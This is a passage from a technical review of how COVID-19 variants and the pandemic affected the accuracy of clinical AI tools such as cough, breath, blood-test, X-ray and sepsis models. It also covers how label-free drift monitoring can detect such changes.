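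The errors also suggest that the variant wasn't the only cause. The test missed 16% of infected patients, up from 8%, which a new variant could explain. But it also gave false alarms to 42% of uninfected patients, up from 20%, and a variant doesn't change the coughs of people who don't have it. Unless the company had lowered the decision threshold between the studies, something else must have changed. Albany Advertiser's *ResApp Health says more work needed on COVID-19 cough test algorithm* lists the causes the company was investigating: new variants, a different mix of other illnesses among the people tested, and confounding and bias in the training data. Either of the last two could produce extra false alarms.

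### Breath samples

Breath tests look for chemicals that the body gives off during an infection. Sharma, Zang and colleagues (2023), in *Portable Breath-Based Volatile Organic Compound Monitoring for the Detection of COVID-19*, studied one at the University of Michigan's hospital. Their device separates the chemicals in a breath sample and measures each one. Using samples from 2021, when Delta and earlier variants were circulating, they picked four markers that together distinguished patients with COVID-19 from other patients.

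These markers detected 88% of infections in the 2021 test samples but only 60% in 53 patients from January to May 2022, when nearly all local infections were Omicron. Specificity stayed at 95% only because the researchers used the same samples from uninfected patients in both comparisons. They then used some of the 2022 patients to find new markers, which detected 24 of the 28 infected patients (86%) set aside for testing.

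The fall from 88% to 60% probably exaggerates the effect of the variant. The 88% comes from only 17 samples, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 99%. The study also had only 24 infected patients in 2021, and the training set used one sample from each of them, so the 17 test samples must have been repeat samples from the same people. The 2022 patients were all new to the system. Some of the loss may therefore have come from testing on unfamiliar patients, and would have occurred even if they had been infected with Delta.

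However, the new markers worked well on unfamiliar patients, so breath still carried a signal of infection in 2022, which the old markers partly missed. It is harder to say whether Omicron itself changed that signal. Sharma and colleagues point out that vaccination, reinfection and new treatments such as Paxlovid could also have altered the chemicals linked to inflammation.

### Blood tests

*Prediction of SARS-CoV-2-positivity from million-scale complete blood counts using machine learning* (Zuin, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of this kind. It used routine blood counts from a Brazilian laboratory company. The researchers trained two models to predict the result of a patient's PCR test, the standard laboratory test for the virus, from counts of red cells, white cells and platelets. One model was trained on data up to 26 June 2020 and the other on data up to 30 September.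 The researchers then tracked the AUC of both until March 2021 over a moving seven-day window. During those months Brazil had its second wave, and the new P.1 variant (later named Gamma) spread through the country.

The older model became less accurate over time, though the paper shows the decline only as a curve on a graph. The newer one kept an AUC above 0.90 for most of the period. Zuin and colleagues take this as a reason to keep retraining models to account for new variants. But the newer model's training data ended before the second wave, when, according to the paper, P.1 had not yet emerged. If P.1 had changed blood counts enough to make a model inaccurate, both models should have lost accuracy. The newer model was also trained on data from about four times as many infected patients (46,508 against 11,386), which may have made it more robust to any variant.

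Zuin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test their explanations separately. Besides P.1, they suggest changes in prevalence, the return of other illnesses as restrictions eased, and PCR tests that failed to detect the new variant. Prevalence is the least convincing explanation, because in their own simulations a related model's AUC stayed between 0.88 and 0.93 while prevalence ranged from 1% to 90%. Other illnesses are more plausible, because a model trained only on COVID-19 data did poorly on 2019 blood counts from people with influenza and other respiratory viruses. Such a model partly detects viral infection in general, so it looks accurate as long as few other viruses are circulating.

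A hospital in Linz, Austria, provides an estimate of how much a system can lose without a major new variant. Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, used data from 2019 and 2020, before Alpha, Delta or Omicron had become common in Austria. They evaluated the same type of model in three ways:

- With patients from both years shuffled at random into training and test sets, the AUC was 0.963.
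- When the test set contained only patients from 2020 who had taken a PCR test, still chosen at random, it was 0.917. The patients from 2019, who could not have had COVID-19, had made the task too easy.
- When the model trained on data up to October 2020 and the test used November and December, it was 0.814.

The last step resembles real use, because a hospital can train a model only on past patients, and it lowered AUC by 0.10. Part of that drop may come from a shortage of examples. The hospital had 291 infected patients before November and 785 in the last two months, so the time-ordered model was trained on roughly 230 infected patients and the shuffled ones on about 620. But a hospital at the start of a wave has the same shortage. Because the drop in Linz occurred without a new variant, a before-and-after study that finds a fall of 0.10 when a variant arrives is not enough to show that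 the variant caused it.

### X-ray systems and severity scores that held up

Some systems lost little or nothing. From November 2020, 12 hospitals in Minnesota ran software that estimated the likelihood of COVID-19 from each new chest X-ray. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) checked the scores against PCR results in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray*. In the first week, 139 of 683 X-rays (20.4%) came from infected patients. Between January and mid-March 2021, 258 of 5,335 (4.8%) did. The AUC was 0.70 in both periods.

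Theory predicts this stable ranking when only prevalence changes, but the alerts were still less useful at lower prevalence. If the hospitals had chosen a threshold with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%, about a third of the flagged patients would have had COVID-19 at a prevalence of 20.4%, but only about one in eleven at 4.8%. The study also ended before Delta and Omicron, so it did not test the software on either variant.

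The software lost more accuracy before the live period than during it. Its AUC was above 0.95 on public image collections but 0.80 on the same hospitals' X-rays from July 2020. In live use it scored only patients whose infection status was unknown or whose PCR test had been negative, and these may have been harder cases. If Sun and colleagues had used the public collections as their baseline, they would have recorded a loss of 0.25 that was not caused by a change in the virus.

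*Longitudinal robustness of a thoracic radiographic AI model for COVID-19 severity prediction* (Drukker, Li and Giger, 2023) provides the clearest evidence against a loss of accuracy. The model reads X-rays of patients already known to have COVID-19 and predicts whether they will need intensive care. It was trained on patients from one institution during the Delta period, then tested on other patients from that period and on 656 patients from the first three weeks of January 2022, when Omicron was dominant. For predicting admission to intensive care within 24 hours, the AUC was 0.76 for Delta patients and 0.77 for Omicron patients. The two groups had similar rates of admission to intensive care and similar shares of X-rays from portable machines, which rules out two common alternative explanations for the stable accuracy. More of the Omicron patients had been immunised.

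The confidence intervals, 0.68 to 0.84 for Delta and 0.73 to 0.80 for Omicron, are too wide to exclude a modest loss of up to 0.08. Predicting severity may also carry over from one variant to another more easily than diagnosis, because the system has to judge how badly the lungs are damaged but doesn't have to tell COVID-19 from other diseases or find infections that leave no mark on the lungs.

Another severity algorithm became more sensitive but less specific after Omicron arrived. *Concordance and generalization of an AI algorithm with real-world clinical data* compared 366 patients from before Omicron with 272 from the Omicron period. Sensitivity for disease of severity level 2 or higher rose from 81% to 89%, while specificity fell from 73% to 67%. It looks as if the algorithm's scores had drifted upwards relative to its threshold, while its ability to tell severe from mild cases stayed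 about the same. A hospital that tracked only sensitivity would have seen an improvement and missed the fall in specificity.

What counts as a loss also depends on the comparison. *Evaluating Biomedical Feature Fusion on Machine Learning's Predictability and Interpretability* reports models that sort COVID-19 patients by severity, trained on one variant and tested on both. These are the AUCs for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with biochemical test results as inputs:

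| | Trained on original strain | Trained on Omicron |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on original strain | 0.667 | 0.681 |
| Tested on Omicron | 0.746 | 0.849 |

The model trained on the original strain scored 0.08 higher on Omicron than on the original strain, so a hospital comparing it only with its own past performance would have seen no reason to act. But a model trained on Omicron scored a further 0.10 higher on that variant, which shows that the old model was much less accurate than it could have been with newer training data. In the X-ray study by Drukker and colleagues, both differences were close to zero, because a model trained on Omicron patients also reached only 0.76.

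### Calendar periods as stand-ins for variants

Most of these studies did not know which variant any particular patient had. They inferred it from the date, which causes two separate problems.

The first is that each period contains some cases of the other variant. Let a be the share of cases in the "old" period that really have the new variant, and b the share in the "new" period that really have the old one. If the system's sensitivity for each variant stays constant, then

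measured difference in sensitivity = (1 − a − b) × true difference.

A badly chosen boundary between variant periods can hide much of a loss in accuracy, because it puts cases of one variant in the other's group. If true sensitivity is 90% for the old variant and 40% for the new one, and a fifth of the cases in each period belong to the other variant, the measured drop is 30 points instead of 50. *Development and Validation of a Robust and Interpretable Early Triaging Support System*, a South Korean study of a model for patients in hospital, starts its Omicron period on 24 November 2021, three days before England reported its first Omicron case. The early part of its "Omicron" group therefore almost certainly consists mainly of patients with Delta.

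A study can reduce this problem by leaving out the weeks of transition. McCartney, Borras and colleagues (2022) did this in a breath study at the University of California, Davis, *Predominant SARS-CoV-2 variant impacts accuracy when screening for infection*. Local surveillance put Omicron at 3–20% of infections in the week of 6 December 2021 and at 98–100% four weeks later. The researchers discarded six samples from mid-December because they could not tell which variant the patients had. That left 12 patients presumed to have Delta, 28 presumed to have Omicron and 96 people without COVID-19. Separate models for the two waves had accuracies of 0.82 and 0.84, compared with 0.73 for a single model covering both.

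The second problem is that other things change along with the variant, however cleanly a study divides the calendar. In the Davis study, 22% of the Delta group had received a vaccine dose, compared with 82% of the Omicron group and 91% of the people without COVID-19. A model for the Delta wave could therefore partly separate infected from uninfected people by anything in their breath that differs between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Symptoms also differed, with 56% of the Delta group having respiratory symptoms when they gave their sample, compared with 82% of the Omicron group. Because of such differences, a calendar comparison may overstate or understate the effect of a variant.

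### What it would take to blame the variant

Write s(v, t) for the system's sensitivity to variant v in month t. A study that compares Delta patients in November with Omicron patients in January measures s(Delta, Nov) − s(Omicron, Jan), which is the sum of two parts:

[s(Delta, Nov) − s(Delta, Jan)] + [s(Delta, Jan) − s(Omicron, Jan)].

One part of the loss would have occurred even if Delta had remained, because of new scanners, new treatments or different patients. The other part is the effect of the variant. Separating the two requires Delta patients from January, whom a study can identify only by sequencing each patient's virus or using another laboratory test that distinguishes the variants. With such tests, the weeks of transition that McCartney and colleagues had to discard become the most valuable, because both variants are present while everything else is nearly the same. Nyberg and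 colleagues used such an overlap in England to compare the severity of Delta and Omicron, and the same design would work for comparing a clinical AI system's errors on the two variants.

The patients also have to come from the same sites. A variant usually reaches some cities before others, so in a given week most of the Omicron cases may come from one hospital and most of the Delta cases from another. Comparing the variants within each hospital and then combining the results prevents differences between the hospitals from being mistaken for an effect of the variant.

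A change in testing policy can lower a system's measured sensitivity even when the virus and the software stay the same. Suppose an X-ray system detects 80% of severe infections and 40% of mild ones, whatever the variant. While a hospital tests only patients who are seriously ill, 80% of the infections it finds might be severe, which gives a sensitivity of 72%. If it then starts testing everyone on arrival and only 20% of the infections it finds are severe, sensitivity drops to 48% because the hospital now counts mild infections that it used to miss. If the new policy begins in the month a variant arrives, the whole 24-point drop will look like an effect of the variant in a before-and-after comparison.

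Even within one hospital and one week, patients with Omicron may differ in immunity from those with Delta, since vaccines protected less well against Omicron. Comparing people with the same number of vaccine doses and the same history of infection would help. The study also needs uninfected patients from the same weeks to detect a rise in false alarms like ResApp's. The software and its threshold must stay fixed throughout.

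Most of the studies had too few patients to reliably detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. A study needs about 200 infected patients with each variant to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that size with a standard statistical test. The Michigan study had 17 test samples from infected patients in 2021, and the Davis study had 12 Delta patients. One variant can replace another within weeks, so a single hospital may never see enough patients with each at the same time. Several hospitals would have to agree to sequence their cases and save the system's outputs before the next variant arrives.

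## What happens to hospital prediction models that were not built for the new disease?

Many hospital prediction models, including the Toronto mortality score, are not designed for any particular virus. They estimate a patient's risk of sepsis (organ failure caused by an infection), kidney injury or death. These models also score patients with a disease that did not exist when the developers collected their data, so the scores can be wrong even when nobody is using them to predict anything about the new disease.

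One reason accuracy falls is that the same inputs no longer imply the same risk. A sepsis model learns that fever, fast breathing and low oxygen often indicate bacterial sepsis. Suppose that 30 of 100 inpatients with these signs have it. Then 100 patients with COVID-19 arrive with the same signs, and only five of them have bacterial sepsis. The proportion across both groups is now 17.5%, but the model still predicts 30%. This change in the relationship between inputs and outcome is called concept shift, and here it happens even though the bacteria have not changed.

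The mix of patients changes too. In spring 2020, hospitals postponed planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. Some models also use missing test results as a predictor, because doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem well. A new testing policy can therefore change the scores of people who never had the virus.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial model from Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020 in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They aligned the hospitals by the week of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

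| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before and the third week after, the share of patients with an alert more than doubled to 21%, partly because the hospitals had fewer patients. If none of the patients who stayed away would have triggered an alert, the original 953 daily alerts spread over 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%. The rest of the rise came from about 410 additional alerts a day. Nurses had 43% more alerts to deal with, even though the number of patients fell by 35%.

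The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". They knew the case first-hand, since one of them chaired the hospital committee that switched the model off. But their letter gives no figures, and Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy. The alert count would look much the same if the alerts had been correct and the patients had simply been sicker.

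Whether an alert on a COVID-19 patient is false also depends on whether the definition of sepsis includes organ failure caused by a virus. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) reported that at five Massachusetts hospitals, 28.2% of admissions with a positive test had sepsis associated with the virus, while 7.1% of all admissions had presumed bacterial sepsis. A model that flagged those COVID-19 patients would have been right about the organ failure, but the alert might still have been of little use because, as Wong and colleagues point out, many hospitals designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection.

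The risk of death associated with the same clinical picture also kept changing. In the Massachusetts study, 33.4% of patients with sepsis from the virus died in the first quarter, in spring 2020, compared with 14.9% in the last, in late 2022. Mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at about 14.5%. A mortality model trained only on bacterial sepsis could therefore have far underestimated the risk for patients with viral sepsis at first and been about right two and a half years later, without any change to the software.

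The Epic model was also weak for reasons unrelated to COVID-19. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 review, describes an external validation at a large academic centre in which the model had an AUC of 0.63 and missed two thirds of patients with sepsis. The Michigan episode is good evidence that a new disease can make an alert system unworkable, but it does not show how much accuracy the model lost.

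### A blood-culture tool that held up

The performance of a Dutch tool changed much less. It uses age, sex, vital signs and routine laboratory values to predict whether bacteria will grow in a patient's blood sample, so that doctors can skip the test when the risk is low. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) ran it at Amsterdam's university hospitals from October 2021 to September 2022 without showing doctors its predictions. The 3,035 emergency visits included 328 by patients with COVID-19, a disease absent from the training data.

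The tool's average AUC was 0.78, within the range of 0.75 to 0.81 from its earlier validations. The researchers plotted the monthly values on a control chart, which marks the range expected from ordinary variation, and no month fell outside it. The share of patients admitted to hospital did go outside its expected range, so the chart showed a change in the hospital even though the tool's accuracy had not measurably fallen.

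But control limits are a weak test with so few patients. An average month had about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures, so chance alone can move the AUC by nearly 0.1 in either direction, and the monthly values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. A limit three standard errors below the average would be about 0.63, so a month with a true AUC of 0.70 would usually have gone undetected.

The yearly average is more informative about the COVID-19 patients. If the tool had ranked every pair of patients that included someone with COVID-19 at random, an AUC of 0.78 would have dropped to about 0.72. This assumes that COVID-19 patients were equally common among positive and negative cultures, so that about a fifth of all pairs included one. The tool is therefore unlikely to have failed completely on these patients, but it could still have performed moderately worse on them, because the 0.78 covers all visits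 together.

Schinkel and colleagues also take the stable Brier score as a sign of good calibration, but the score doesn't show whether the predicted risks were right. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. It depends on both calibration and how well the model ranks patients by risk. Their score of 0.10 is also close to the 0.116 that would result from giving every patient a risk of 13.4%, the share of cultures that were positive.

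There are good reasons to expect this tool to be more robust than a sepsis alert. Its label, bacteria in a blood sample, means the same thing whatever else the patient has. The tool also scored only patients whose doctors had already ordered a culture. The study began a year and a half after the first wave, so it did not test the tool in the weeks when the Michigan nurses complained.

### Why alerts can get worse while the AUC stays flat

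If every patient's score rises but their order stays the same, the AUC doesn't change, but a hospital that alerts above a fixed threshold will immediately see more alerts. In this invented example, a model sorts 1,000 patients into three risk groups, and the hospital alerts at a predicted risk of 20% or more. Then a new disease and more intensive testing move every prediction up a step.

| Patients | With sepsis | Predicted risk before | Predicted risk after |
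|---|---|---|---|
| 605 | 5 | 1% | 6% |
| 265 | 15 | 6% | 23% |
| 130 | 30 | 23% | 60% |

The model ranks the patients in the same order as before, so the AUC is still 0.83. Alerts rise from 130 to 395. Sensitivity rises from 60% to 90%, but the share of alerts that are correct falls from 23% (30 of 130) to 11% (45 of 395). The predictions add up to 175 cases of sepsis, up from about 52, while the true number is still 50.

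Something like this happened at a community hospital in Nürtingen, Germany. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury on older records from Nürtingen and from a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. They then tested each hospital's models on its later patients. The AUC did not change significantly between years for any of the six models. These are the results for sepsis:

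| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nürtingen: AUC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| Nürtingen: patients with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Nürtingen: patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| Bad Oeynhausen: AUC | – | 0.974 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| Bad Oeynhausen: patients with sepsis | – | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Bad Oeynhausen: patients with an alert | – | 12.8% | 12.5% | 12.8% |

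In Nürtingen, sepsis was as common in 2021 as in 2018, but the model flagged almost 50% more patients. Even if it had caught every case, at most 14% of its alerts could have been correct in 2018 and at most 10% in 2021. The predicted risks for sepsis and delirium also moved away from the observed frequencies there.

COVID-19 is probably not the main cause, because the rise began before the pandemic. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that the growing number of entries in each patient's record raised the scores, but records also grew in Bad Oeynhausen, where alerts stayed level. Sepsis models can also lose accuracy over a decade without any new disease. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a model built on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010. Among 100 patients from 2017–2019, 11 would have sepsis. The model would miss one more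 of these 11, and wrongly flag seven more of the other 89, than it would have at its 2008–2010 accuracy.

Despite the extra alerts, Cabanillas Silva and colleagues report no loss of clinical usefulness. They measured usefulness by net benefit, which is the number of true alerts minus a penalty for each false one, divided by the number of patients. The penalty depends on the decision threshold. Nürtingen's sepsis threshold was a risk of 2.67%, which means accepting about 36 false alerts for each true one. By that measure, 53 additional false alerts per 1,000 patients count only as much as 1.5 missed cases of sepsis. That trade-off may be acceptable when staff have time to check each patient. In a ward as stretched as Michigan's in April 2020, a false alert does more harm because it takes a nurse away from another patient.

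The study has two other limits. The researchers scored patients at the end of their stay, when the record is fullest, so the AUCs are higher than a model would reach on the first day. They also averaged over whole years, which would have diluted a six-week surge of alerts in spring 2020. The paper's finding that alerts did not surge during the pandemic therefore does not contradict the weekly US count.

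A change in how common the outcome is can have a similar effect, and this has also happened with models built for COVID-19. *Assessment of the Performance Consistency of an Adverse Outcome Prediction Tool* tested one such model on 2,892 new admissions to the hospitals where researchers had first validated it. The model still ranked patients fairly well, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct because fewer patients died or needed a ventilator. In *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population*, English models that accounted for infection levels lost calibration when infections followed a pattern absent from their training data, but they ranked people no less accurately.

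### Deaths after surgery in Munich

The models that also lost ranking ability predicted death in hospital after an operation. Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, built two of them at a Munich university hospital from information available before surgery. One combined many small decision trees and the other was a neural network. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, used software that automatically tries many model types and settings to produce 269 models.

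Both studies also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which is roughly the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. When deaths are rare, false alarms lower the AUPR more than they lower the AUC.

| | AUC before | AUC, April–May 2020 | AUPR before | AUPR, April–May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andonov and colleagues, decision trees | 0.951 | 0.914 | 0.144 | 0.074 |
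| Andonov and colleagues, neural network | 0.942 | 0.914 | 0.187 | 0.074 |
| Kagerbauer and colleagues, average of 269 models | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

About 1% of patients died in both periods, so rarer deaths are unlikely to explain the drop in AUPR. But emergencies rose from 18% to 23% of cases, and more patients had severe illnesses besides the one that required surgery. At a threshold fixed in advance, the decision-tree model gave about 33 more false alarms per 1,000 survivors.

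These results are based on only 22 deaths among the 2,251 patients in the first wave, and the confidence interval for the decision-tree model's AUC in that wave, 0.871 to 0.957, includes its earlier value. The second study covers the same hospital, the same two months and the same number of patients, so it almost certainly tests its 269 models on the same 22 deaths and is not independent confirmation. Its very small p-values show that the models gave similar results on these patients, but not that another 2,251 patients would have given the same result.

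The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. Kagerbauer and colleagues compare the first wave with January to March 2020, when the models did unusually well. On held-back patients from 2014–2019, the average AUC was 0.90 and the average AUPR was 0.12. Against that earlier baseline, the AUPR fell by about 40% in the first wave instead of almost 70%.

Results from later months suggest that any real loss in performance came more from the disruption of surgery than from the virus. The decision-tree model's AUC recovered to 0.944 in the second wave, from October 2020 to May 2021, when Germany had far more infections than in the first wave but the hospital's mix of operations was closer to normal. Such a temporary loss is hard to correct. Kagerbauer and colleagues tried giving recent patients more weight, training only on the last six months and rescaling the inputs, but none of these prevented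 the drop. Andonov and colleagues added the first wave to the training data and got worse predictions afterwards, but first-wave patients made up only about 2% of that data, so ordinary variation between training runs may be part of the reason.

### Follow-up of models in use

The largest recent follow-up examined a score used outside hospital. The US Veterans Health Administration uses it to estimate the chance that each primary-care patient will be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for more than five million veterans a year from 2016 to 2020. The AUC remained stable, but among patients in the top tenth of scores, the share who were admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,300 more false positives in a year. The predicted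 risks were also inaccurate for the patients at highest risk, for whom the score matters most.

This score works differently from the Epic model because it always flags the top tenth. The number of flagged patients can't surge, so the only thing that can change is how many of them are flagged correctly:

share of flagged patients with the outcome = sensitivity × (share of all patients with the outcome) ÷ (share flagged).

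The model's sensitivity was 48% in both 2016 and 2020, so it identified the same proportion of the veterans who were admitted or died. But the share of all veterans who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, and this fall alone accounts for almost the whole decline in performance. It also explains why Kolla and colleagues could not reduce the drift by removing the inputs that had changed most.

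Kolla and colleagues link the change to the pandemic, when people avoided hospitals, but the timing only partly fits. About two thirds of the fall came between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. The 90-day follow-up for the December 2019 scores ended in March 2020, when the first wave had only just reached the United States, so something else must have lowered admissions that winter.

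The decline also distorted a measure of care quality. Veterans Affairs offices track the share of high-risk patients who receive palliative care, and they use the score to decide who is high-risk. That share barely changed, from 2.9% for 2018 to 2.8% for 2020. But the proportion of those palliative-care patients who neither died nor were admitted within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%, so the group counted for 2020 was less seriously ill.

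Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems between 2023 and 2025 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). One of the four, Michigan, had gone back to using the original model for alerts before it switched to the new one. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, which ran silently alongside it. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

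Alert volume remains a problem despite better ranking. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came within the 12 hours before sepsis began. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each site had tuned the model to its own patients. A threshold copied from another hospital could therefore produce far too many alerts or far too few.

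The 2026 study did not test how the new version performs when an unfamiliar infection arrives, and its definition of sepsis would make that hard to judge. The study counts a patient as having sepsis if organ function worsens around the time that doctors take a culture and start antibiotics. In the first weeks of an outbreak, doctors who cannot rule out bacteria would probably do both for many patients with the new virus. If such a patient's organ function also worsened, an alert would count as correct whether or not any bacteria were present.

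## Can a monitor notice the change before the correct diagnoses are known?

A monitor can often detect a change in the patients or the system's outputs before any diagnoses are confirmed, because images and scores are logged immediately, while a confirmed diagnosis may take weeks or never come. Those data alone cannot establish whether the system has become less accurate. Label-free monitoring uses only the data available without confirmed diagnoses. Some methods only test whether recent patients differ from earlier ones. Others estimate the accuracy itself, which requires stronger assumptions.

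### From a month of X-rays to a p-value

An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 50,000 numbers, far too many to compare reliably across a few hundred patients, so the monitor first compresses each image. It can do this with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reduce an image to a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. Alternatively, it can use the clinical AI system's output scores. For example, a system that checks for 14 findings turns each X-ray into 14 numbers. This second method is called black box shift detection because it doesn't require access to the system's inner workings.

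The monitor then compares recent patients with a baseline. A common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two patients. With the widely used Gaussian kernel, the similarity is 1 for identical patients and close to 0 for very different ones. If a and a′ are two patients drawn at random from the baseline, and b and b′ are two recent patients, then

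MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)],

where E means the average over all such pairs. The formula adds up the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only in that case, so with enough patients the MMD can pick up any kind of difference.

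In an invented example, the system outputs only "flagged" or "not flagged", and k is 1 if two patients have the same output and 0 otherwise. The system flagged 20 of 100 baseline patients and 40 of 100 recent ones. The probability that two patients have the same output is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 for two baseline patients, 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 for two recent patients, and 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56 for one from each group. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

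To check whether chance could produce a difference of 0.08, the monitor repeatedly splits the 200 patients at random into two groups of 100 and recalculates the MMD. The p-value, here about 0.003, is the share of these random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05, then when nothing has changed, about one test in 20 will still raise an alarm. A hospital that tests 20 systems once a week should expect roughly one false alarm a week.

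A rare variant is hard to detect in this way. If a share w of recent patients are of a new kind and the others resemble the baseline, then

MMD²(baseline, recent) = w² × MMD²(baseline, new kind).

Doubling the number of patients only halves the random noise in the estimate, so when the share of patients with the new variant halves, the monitor needs four times as many patients. A monitor that needs 1,000 patients when 20% have the new variant needs about 16,000 when 5% do.

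A change in the outputs can also have several meanings. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) shows how to interpret it when only the frequency of the disease has changed. Using a system's known sensitivity and specificity, the monitor can work backwards from the share of patients flagged:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

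In the made-up hospital with the X-ray reader, sensitivity and specificity were both 90% in the first winter. In the next winter, the system flagged 22 of 100 patients, which gives an estimated prevalence of 0.12 ÷ 0.8 = 15%. The true prevalence was still 20%. The estimate was too low because the formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, so missed cases of the new variant and slightly fewer false alarms that month show up as a fall in pneumonia.

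### Chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detectors on a real outbreak, COVID-19. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from 78,542 adults, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. The system they monitored looked for 14 findings and had been adapted to the hospitals with 10,000 X-rays from 2016, so it could not report COVID-19. One detector used 512 numbers per image from an autoencoder, another used the system's 14 output scores, and a third combined the two. All three used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

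For the COVID-19 test, the researchers compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from another, separated by a 30-day gap, and moved both periods forward through time. The system's average AUC across the 14 findings hardly changed when the first wave arrived, but the combined detector raised an alarm after a delay. It also reacted to the end of the wave.

The design accounts for some of the delay. A 30-day window mixes the first COVID-19 patients with earlier patients, and the researchers had to lengthen the windows when too few people came to hospital. The moving baseline also explains the reaction at the end of the wave. Once both windows contain many COVID-19 patients, they look alike, and the disappearance of the disease registers as a new change. A detector with a moving baseline can therefore stop raising alarms while the new disease is still present.

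Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect a change in the data. But the AUC may have stayed flat because the system recognised its 14 findings as well as before, in which case the alarm concerned a change that did no measurable harm to that task. Alternatively, the system may have become worse at recognising some findings without much effect on the average. When the researchers simulated a change in the mix of hospital sites, the average scores moved by less than 3%, while the scores for single findings moved more. The labels are also imperfect, because software extracted them from radiologists' reports. None of the figures shows how the system handled COVID-19 patients as a group.

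The alarm also does not show what had changed. In March 2020, images with hazy patches in both lungs became common, and patients with other complaints stayed away. Either change would have altered the mix of images.

Changes are harder to detect with fewer images. In another simulation, the researchers filled a growing share of the recent sample with X-rays from men. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined detector's p-value fell below 0.05 when these added X-rays made up 40% of the recent sample. With 500, it never fell below 0.1, even at 50%, the highest share tested. Since 500 images per sample were enough to detect the first wave, the wave must have changed the images far more than a large surplus of men does. A variant with subtler effects could easily go undetected at that sample size, and a small hospital may need months to collect 4,000 chest X-rays.

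The detectors were also much more sensitive to some patient groups than to others. Filling 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% with patients over 65. Rarity doesn't seem to explain the difference. The researchers first suspected it did, because the younger group made up 6% of patients and the older group 62%, but the detectors picked up a surplus of inpatients, the largest class of patient, more easily than a surplus of outpatients. Because the reason is unknown, a hospital can't assume that a detector that works for one kind of change will work for another.

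### Shifts and updates in seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri and colleagues monitored hospital records instead of images, using data from 143,049 patients admitted to the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. They first used artificially altered data to compare several ways of compressing records and testing for differences. The best combination applied the MMD to the output of their mortality model, and they used it in the rest of the study.

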